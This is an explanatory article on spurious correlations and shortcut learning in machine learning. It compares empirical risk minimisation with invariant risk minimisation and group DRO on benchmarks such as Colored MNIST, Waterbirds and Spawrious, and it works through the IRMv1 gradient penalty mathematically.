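# Spurious correlations in training data: do invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation beat empirical risk minimisation?

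## What is a spurious correlation, and why does ordinary training learn it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but that nobody expects to hold where the model will be used. A model that relies on such a feature can do very well in testing and then fail in ways that look absurd to a person. The problem has many names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that the research communities that use these names mostly cite their own members.

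Two proposals try to prevent the failure by changing what training minimises. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes searching for features whose link to the label stays the same across all the conditions under which the data arose. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) proposes group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group in the data has the highest loss. Researchers have argued since then over whether either method beats ordinary training.

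The usual illustration is Arjovsky and colleagues' thought experiment about cows and camels. In a collection of labelled photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures reaches a low error but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The landscape is the shortcut, and the shape of the animal is the core feature, whose relation to the label should hold everywhere.

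In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image classifier. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. They then measured the effect on pictures from wildlife cameras, which are fixed in place and so keep the same background. Their network misclassified 19% of new animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% of those from other locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not account for the difference.

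A well-documented medical example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The researchers trained one network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third, Indiana University. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Much of the 0.931 seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, while a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital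 scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the shortcut. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are uncertain and the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be noise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large for noise to explain.

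In this study, the team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The study is often mistakenly retold as if the pneumonia network had been the one reading the token. Cropping out the token would have left plenty of other cues to the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 image regions on average were each enough to identify the source.

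### What ordinary training assumes

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take *n* training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that grows as the prediction $f(x_i)$ gets worse. ERM selects the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{f} \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

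Every example has the same weight in this sum, whichever hospital or pasture it came from.

The case for ERM depends on the assumption that training examples and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). If so, the average loss over a large held-out sample is a good estimate of the expected loss in use. Otherwise, the average may bear little relation to what the user cares about.

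Under that assumption, a classifier is right to rely on a shortcut. Suppose cows and camels are equally common. The animal's shape, which is blurred or half hidden in some pictures, indicates the right label 90% of the time, the background does so 95% of the time, and the two err independently. If a picture shows a cow's shape on sand, the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cow and the background gives odds of 19 to 1 for a camel. Combined, the odds are 19 to 9 for a camel, a probability of about 68%. The best possible classifier for this distribution therefore labels the animal a camel, and a larger sample from the same distribution only brings trained models closer to that answer.

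Learning a shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on held-out ones. Held-out data don't reveal a shortcut if the split is random, because the same landscapes appear in both the training and held-out sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example. The training images showed stars only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A standard network easily classified new images with this layout but did no better than guessing when the positions varied. The training data fit at least three rules, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data showed that the researchers intended the rule based on shape.

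### Where the correlations come from

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a feature can become linked to a label without causing it. It draws on the causal analysis in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

The label may produce the feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so the drain appears in the X-ray because of the diagnosis. A model that detects drains will miss a patient who has just reached the emergency department and has no drain yet.

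A common cause may affect both the feature and the label. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book reviews also get more "helpful" votes. Cheerful wording then predicts helpfulness because the type of product affects both. The pneumonia X-rays are another example, since the share of patients with the disease and the look of the images both depend on the hospital.

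A spurious correlation can also come from how the data were selected. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then correlate with high scores in the dataset, whether or not it does among all films.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and grass to selection bias, but as Geirhos and colleagues point out, grazing cows do usually stand on grass. Even a perfectly representative collection of cow photographs would therefore contain the shortcut. Calling any of these links spurious also requires judgement. Genre may be a fair clue to a film's score in one application and an unwanted one in another, and Veitch and colleagues leave that decision to the analyst.

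The right remedy also depends on how the spurious correlation arises. Veitch and colleagues worked out what must be true of a model whose predictions stay the same when only the shortcut changes. If the input causes the label, as when a review's text affects the votes it receives, and the shortcut is linked to the label through a common cause, the predictions must be statistically independent of the shortcut. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the words, the predictions must be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and a developer who enforces the wrong one may discard useful information and still leave the model relying on the shortcut.

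### Why networks prefer the easier feature

In the calculation above, the model relied on the background more than the shape because the background predicted the label better. Neural networks also rely on shortcuts that predict the label only as well as the core feature does, or less well. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated it with images made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten zero or one from MNIST, and the other showed a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zero always came with a car and one with a truck, so either half could be used to predict the class. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Randomly swapping the vehicles hardly changed the outputs, while swapping the digits left the outputs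 unrelated to the label. The networks ignored the vehicles even though they were learnable, as a network that saw only the vehicles got 95.4% right.

In a second experiment, the simple feature was a less accurate predictor than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. They gave small networks one feature that could classify 95% of examples with a single straight boundary, and many others that could each classify 100% but whose classes alternated in seven bands. The networks relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% on the banded features. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome.

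These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that such total reliance on one feature occurs more widely. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that reliance varied by degree. They separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it), and they compare a network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. This comparison excludes the reliance that the cow calculation already explains. Networks still relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, over a core feature that was right 90% of the time, when the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The excess grew with the depth of the network. Linear models showed little of it, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce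 it.

Hermann and colleagues got a similar result with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. That would help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which normally take up more of a photograph than the animal does.

### Environments and groups

IRM and group DRO both need information that ERM does without, and they need different information. An environment is a part of the data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one country. A group contains the examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, such as cows on sand. Take 2,000 photographs from each of two countries:

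| Group | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 800 | 900 |
| Cows on sand | 200 | 100 |
| Camels on sand | 800 | 900 |
| Camels on grass | 200 | 100 |

Each column is an environment and each row is a group. ERM pools all 4,000 photographs and uses neither environment nor group labels. In the pooled data, an animal on grass is a cow 85% of the time, so the background looks like a useful feature. IRM uses the environment labels. An animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in country A and 90% in country B. This change is evidence that the link between background and animal is unstable, so nobody has to know beforehand that the background is the problem. Group DRO uses the group labels, which means somebody must have identified the shortcut and recorded its value for every training example. It can then give extra weight to the minority groups, cows on sand and camels on grass,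 which are rare in training and for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

Standard practice often discards the record of where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues cite MNIST, whose makers collected digits from different writers under different conditions, then shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Shuffling brings the dataset closer to i.i.d., but it erases the information about what varied from writer to writer.

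The two methods also lead to different tests. The natural measure for IRM is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on an environment absent from training. For group DRO it is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model classifies worst.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose that the shortcut points the right way for 95% of examples, and that a model classifies 99% of these correctly but only 40% of the other 5%. Its average accuracy is

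$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9605,$$

or about 96%, while its worst-group accuracy is 40% if the minority examples form a single group. The average barely registers a repair, either. If a new model doubles the minority figure to 80% and loses two points on the majority, the average goes from 96.05% to 96.15%.

Sagawa and colleagues found gaps of this size in ordinary networks. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, ERM's test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in celebrity portraits and gender is the shortcut, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The gaps did not appear in the training data, where these networks classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly. When they stopped training early on Waterbirds, test accuracy was only 6.7% on the worst group but still 93.8%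 on average.

In the chest-drain case, the network does worst on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax with an overall AUC of 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed its errors, found that many of the missed cases had no drain, and labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80% of the positive cases, so treated patients dominated the overall score, although the untreated condition is the life-threatening one. The same shortcut can also cause a performance gap between groups of people. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant difference between male and female patients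 in pneumothorax detection that was no longer significant once the data were balanced for drains.

An average can also hide a model's failure on a whole diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found two models that recognised none of 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax, though one of them caught 64% of infiltrations.

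Developers also choose between models by their average accuracy, usually on validation data held out from the same source as the training data. Delzer and Bender point out that this data often contains the same spurious correlations. The model with the highest validation average may therefore be the one that relies most on the shortcut.

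## How do Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and similar datasets test for shortcuts?

To test whether a training method avoids a shortcut, researchers need data in which they know the shortcut and can break its link to the label. They added the shortcut to some of the standard datasets and picked an existing one in others. How a dataset was built determines what a method has to do to score well on it.

### Colored MNIST

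Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST, in four steps:

1. They gave each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
3. They copied the final label into a colour code, then flipped the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
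4. They coloured the digit red if the code was 1 and green if it was 0.

Each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels, according to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023).

Because of the label flips, a model that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time, but it gets 75% in every environment. The accuracy of a model that looks only at colour depends on how often the colour code matches the label:

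| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Pooled training data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Using both features doesn't help on the training data. When shape and colour point to different labels in the pooled data, the colour is right with probability

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 0.65,$$

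so the most accurate rule is to follow the colour every time. In the test environment the same calculation gives about 0.04. The label flips are what make colour the better feature in training. Without them, shape would predict the label perfectly and a good enough learner would have no use for colour.

ERM's accuracy was roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. No general rule based on shape and colour should beat 85% in training, so the network had probably memorised some of the noisy labels. The same kind of network trained on grayscale digits scored 73.0% at test, close to the ceiling of 75%, and IRM scored 66.9% on the coloured digits.

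### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. They cut along the outlines supplied with CUB. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background, and 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

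Unlike the digits in Colored MNIST, the birds in Waterbirds should be enough to predict the label perfectly, since the species determines it. The background is right only 95% of the time. If a network relies on the background, simplicity bias is therefore a more likely explanation than in Colored MNIST, where relying on colour is the best available rule.

The other two datasets already contained the correlation. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and gender works as a shortcut because few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers helped create the dataset, and its contradictions often contain a negation word. Sagawa and colleagues marked every pair whose second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model that relies on these words would misclassify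 a pair such as "All the guests arrived on time" and "Nobody was late", where the first sentence entails the second.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word | 0.7% |

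Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each, and MultiNLI has six. The official MultiNLI test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard gives no scores by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

Sagawa and colleagues could fully control the test set only in Waterbirds. They placed half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares of the training data. They acknowledge that a balanced validation set is not usually available. With about 1,200 validation images, an ordinary random split would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would change the accuracy on that group by seven percentage points.

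### Reversing a correlation or reweighting known groups

Colored MNIST and Waterbirds both penalise a model for using the shortcut, but their test data differ from their training data in different ways. In Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so any mixture of the two falls within that range. In the test environment, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time, so a method that only guards against mixtures of the training environments doesn't protect against this change. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and they designed IRM to extrapolate from the change between the two training environments.

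In Waterbirds, every group in the test set also occurs in training. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the training images and a much larger share of the test images, but the images themselves are of the same kind. The test distribution is therefore a reweighting of the four training groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy when all the weight falls on the group the model classifies least accurately. Sagawa and colleagues defined the distributions that group DRO guards against as exactly these reweightings.

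Whether a test counts as extrapolation also depends on the labels a method receives, so a Colored MNIST result is hard to interpret without knowing them. The training data contain all four combinations of label and colour, and the colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the images. Among images with the same label, colour is unrelated to the digit shown. If the training images are grouped by label and colour instead of by environment, the test environment is therefore another reweighting of the same groups, in which the share of mismatched images rises from 15% to 90%. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, grouped the data this way, and group DRO reached 73.1% on the worst group, against 3.4% for ERM.

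Results also depend on which version of the dataset is used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that includes a modified Colored MNIST. This version divides all 70,000 MNIST digits among the three environments, keeps them at 28 by 28 pixels, and holds out each environment in turn, which creates three tasks. Only one of these is the original test. If the held-out environment is the one with 10% colour flips, the training environments have 20% and 90%, and colour matches the label 45% of the time in the pooled data. If the held-out environment is the one with 20% flips, the figure is 50%. In both cases colour is close to useless for predicting the training labels, so ERM can reduce its training error much more by learning shape.

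The scores fit this account. With hyperparameters chosen on data from the training environments, ERM got 72.7% and 73.2% on these two tasks and 10.0% on the third. DomainBed's summary table reports the average, 52.0%, which is close to chance even though ERM came close to the best achievable score on two tasks and failed only the third. A method that also solved the third task would raise the average by only about 21 points.

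### Labelling errors in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (2022) describes two flaws in Waterbirds. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may show both a landbird and a waterbird. The dataset also labels some landbird species as waterbirds.

In Waterbirds, the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee are wrongly labelled as waterbirds. A careless text search probably caused the errors, since all three names contain "tern" and terns are on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds. If the 200 species are roughly equally common, these three make up about 6% of the images labelled as waterbirds. A model that classified these birds correctly would be marked wrong on those images.

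After the *MaskTune* team removed the images with extra birds and corrected the labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Group DRO scored 8.5 points higher than ERM on the same corrected images. The corrections may not explain ERM's whole rise, because its worst-group accuracy also varies a great deal with the training settings. But bad data probably caused some of the errors that seemed to come from reliance on backgrounds.

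The labelling errors can also distort comparisons between test sets. Jo and colleagues made a harder version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy should have fallen, but it rose from 90.6% on the ordinary version to 91.7% on the harder one. The mislabelled species are neither waterfowl nor seabirds, so the harder version had excluded them from the minority group. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the ordinary version, which was higher than its score on the harder one.

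A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists all three as water birds, despite the corrections.

### Spawrious

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) argues that the older datasets have become too easy or were always too simple. Group DRO already exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and coloured digits lack the complex backgrounds of real photographs. With only two classes, a model can also be right half the time by guessing.

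Their replacement has 152,064 images of four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced the images from text prompts. A second model wrote captions for them, and the researchers discarded any image whose caption lacked key words such as "dog". Every class has the same number of images, so a method cannot improve its results by correcting for a rare class.

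Spawrious contains two kinds of spurious correlation. In the one-to-one kind, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining images share a neutral background. In the easy version, for example, bulldogs appear mostly in the desert and labradors mostly on dirt, with the rest of both on the beach. At test, every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador is in the desert. Neither combination occurs in training, so reweighting the training images cannot produce the test set, whereas Waterbirds has 56 counterexamples in its training set.

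The many-to-many kind links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. During training, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on dirt or in the jungle, and labradors and corgis only in snow or on the beach. In the pooled training data, the background always identifies which pair a dog belongs to, but not its breed. At test time, the two pairs swap backgrounds.

ERM with ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 71.3% on the hard one-to-one test and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many test. On new images with the same backgrounds as in training, every method Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98% to 99%. The difficulty levels are only a rough guide. Lynch and colleagues set them by how well ERM did, without a theory of what makes one combination harder, and ResNet-50 did worse on the medium many-to-many test (53.1%) than on the hard one.

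Waterbirds and Spawrious remain in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes them in tests of a vision-language model, which receives each picture with a written instruction to ignore the background.

### What a score shows about the features a model uses

High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is good evidence that the background seldom overrides the bird, but weak evidence about any cue that the group labels leave out. Jo and colleagues tested such a cue by retraining on a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary version, even though both training sets included blond men.

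A low score can also have several causes. A model may fail on waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, because it was trained on only 56 of them, or because some of them are mislabelled meadowlarks. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), which built tasks from pairs of objects that occur together in photographs, cautions that a strong correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the model relies on it. For this and other reasons, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, conclude that some of these benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance.

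The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number. In the hard one-to-one version of Spawrious, dachshunds appear mostly on mountains in training, and bulldogs do at test. Lynch and colleagues found that ERM mistook these bulldogs for dachshunds. With four classes, a model that was merely bad at recognising bulldogs would not be expected to mistake them for dachshunds in particular.

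In Colored MNIST, a score far below 50% is hard to explain except by reliance on colour. A high score is less conclusive, because a model that always predicted the opposite of the label that colour indicated in training would score 90% at test without using the digit's shape. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reports that one variant of its method, which penalises differences between environments in how much the loss gradients vary, scored 65.6% in training and 73.8% at test. A model that used only shape should do about equally well on both, so this one's test score may come partly from a slight tendency to predict against the colour.

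Ramé and colleagues also tested their models on grayscale digits, a more direct check of whether they relied on colour. IRM's network scored 65.6% on the coloured test images and 66.1% on the grayscale ones, as expected if it mostly ignored colour. ERM's network scored 14.0% on the coloured images but 71.0% on the grayscale ones, so it had learned to recognise the shapes but followed colour when it was present.

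## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with a regression problem small enough to solve by hand:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

Each $N$ is random noise with the mean and variance given in brackets. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares fit within each gives these coefficients:

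| Inputs used | General formula | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2})$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both: coefficient of $X_1$ | $1 / (\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both: coefficient of $X_2$ | $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ stays the same in both environments. It is also the least accurate of the three in training, with a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the regressions that use $X_2$ have errors below 1. ERM on an equal mix of the two environments therefore gives coefficients of 0.94 for $X_2$ and 0.06 for $X_1$. These coefficients predict well as long as $X_2$ keeps following $Y$. In a test environment where $X_2$ is always one million, ERM's prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the regression on $X_1$ is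 as accurate as before.

Several older remedies fail on this problem too. One minimises the error in the worst training environment, as group DRO does with groups. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. Every such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952. Domain adaptation methods look for features that have the same distribution in every environment, so they would reject $X_1$, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method from statistics, looks for variables that leave prediction errors with the same distribution in each environment, so it would also reject $X_1$, because the variance of the noise in $Y$ doubles too.

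### The principle

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (They use "classifier" for the last step in regression too.) Writing $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, they define IRM as this problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

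The constraint means that, once the features are fixed, training a separate classifier for any one environment would not reduce the loss there. With squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this is equivalent to requiring that inputs with the same feature values have the same average label in every environment where those values occur. In Colored MNIST, a red digit has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a representation consisting only of colour does not meet this condition.

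A representation that discards all information can satisfy the invariance constraint, just as a regression with no inputs has the same coefficients in every environment. IRM excludes such useless solutions by also minimising the sum of losses across environments, so it chooses the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones.

Whether an invariance found in training holds elsewhere depends on what may change. Arjovsky and colleagues allow new environments to change how any of the inputs arise and, within limits, the amount of noise in $Y$, but the average value of $Y$ given its direct causes must stay the same. They state that a predictor is then invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$, and that this predictor also has the lowest worst-case error. In the regression example, it is the rule that uses $X_1$.

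### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The IRM problem has two levels of optimisation, because checking each candidate representation means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. This is impractical inside a neural network's training loop, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the problem in stages with IRMv1, an objective that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first turned the constraint into a penalty. The objective becomes the sum of losses plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

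The obvious measure is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Take the regression example with the features $(X_1, cX_2)$, where the number $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The invariant solution is $c = 0$. When $c$ is small but not zero, the best classifier for the environment makes up for the shrunken feature with a huge coefficient, and the distance explodes. A better measure comes from the equations that define the least-squares solution:

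$$\left\| \, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\, Y\big] \, \right\|^2$$

The expression inside the bars is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and computing it doesn't require solving for the best classifier. For $\sigma^2 = 10$ the two measures compare as follows:

| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the least-squares equations |
|---|---|---|
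| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent on the first measure would push $c$ away from the invariant solution unless $c$ started exactly there. The second measure equals $100c^2$, which decreases smoothly as $c$ approaches that solution.

If we halve every feature and double $w$, the predictions don't change, but the penalty falls to a quarter. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the model any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing $w$ in advance. The model can still make the same predictions, because $\Phi$ can absorb any change that $w$ would have made.

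They then showed that, for linear models, the fixed classifier can be a single number, 1. The representation then produces the prediction itself, and the "classifier" multiplies it by 1. The expression inside the bars above is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$. Writing the penalty as a gradient extends it to other losses and gives the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

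The gradient shows whether the loss in an environment would fall if all the model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. In classification, this scaling makes the model more or less confident, so the penalty is zero when the overall level of confidence suits every environment. A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is too confident where colour is right 80% of the time and not confident enough where it is right 90% of the time, and no single scale removes both errors.

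The code estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, and squaring a noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by splitting each sample in two, computing the gradient on each half and multiplying the results.

Replacing the classifier $w$ with a fixed number weakens the test for invariance. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, confirmed that a single number does as well as any linear classifier. But the original definition allows $w$ to be any function, and some predictors pass the linear test but fail this stricter one. Arjovsky and colleagues had raised this possibility and left it for later work.

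### The penalty on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has the same structure as the regression example, with shape and colour in place of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Kamath and colleagues reduced each image to two bits to solve the problem exactly. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ with the sign flipped 25% of the time, and the colour $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with the sign flipped 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other.

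With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, the gradient in the penalty for a predictor $\varphi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(X) - Y)\,\varphi(X)\big]$$

A predictor that uses only the shape has the form $\varphi = aX_1$. Since $X_1^2$ is always 1 and the average of $X_1 Y$ is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, the gradient is $a(a - 0.5)$, which is zero at $a = 0.5$ in both environments.

For a predictor that uses only the colour, $\varphi = bX_2$, the average of $X_2 Y$ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The gradients are $b(b - 0.6)$ and $b(b - 0.8)$, so a nonzero $b$ would have to be 0.6 to make the first gradient zero and 0.8 to make the second zero. Any nonzero $b$ therefore incurs a penalty in at least one environment.

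| Predictor | Gradient, colour 80% right | Gradient, colour 90% right | Average training loss | Loss with colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: $0.5X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Colour: $0.7X_2$ | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.255 | 1.305 |
| ERM: $0.29X_1 + 0.60X_2$ | 0.042 | −0.042 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM has the lowest training loss. Its prediction always has the sign that the colour indicates, so when the correlation reverses, its loss is nearly twice that of always predicting 0. The exact IRM problem and its linear version both select the shape predictor here. Kamath and colleagues found two-bit settings with other noise levels in which a predictor that uses colour passes the linear test too.

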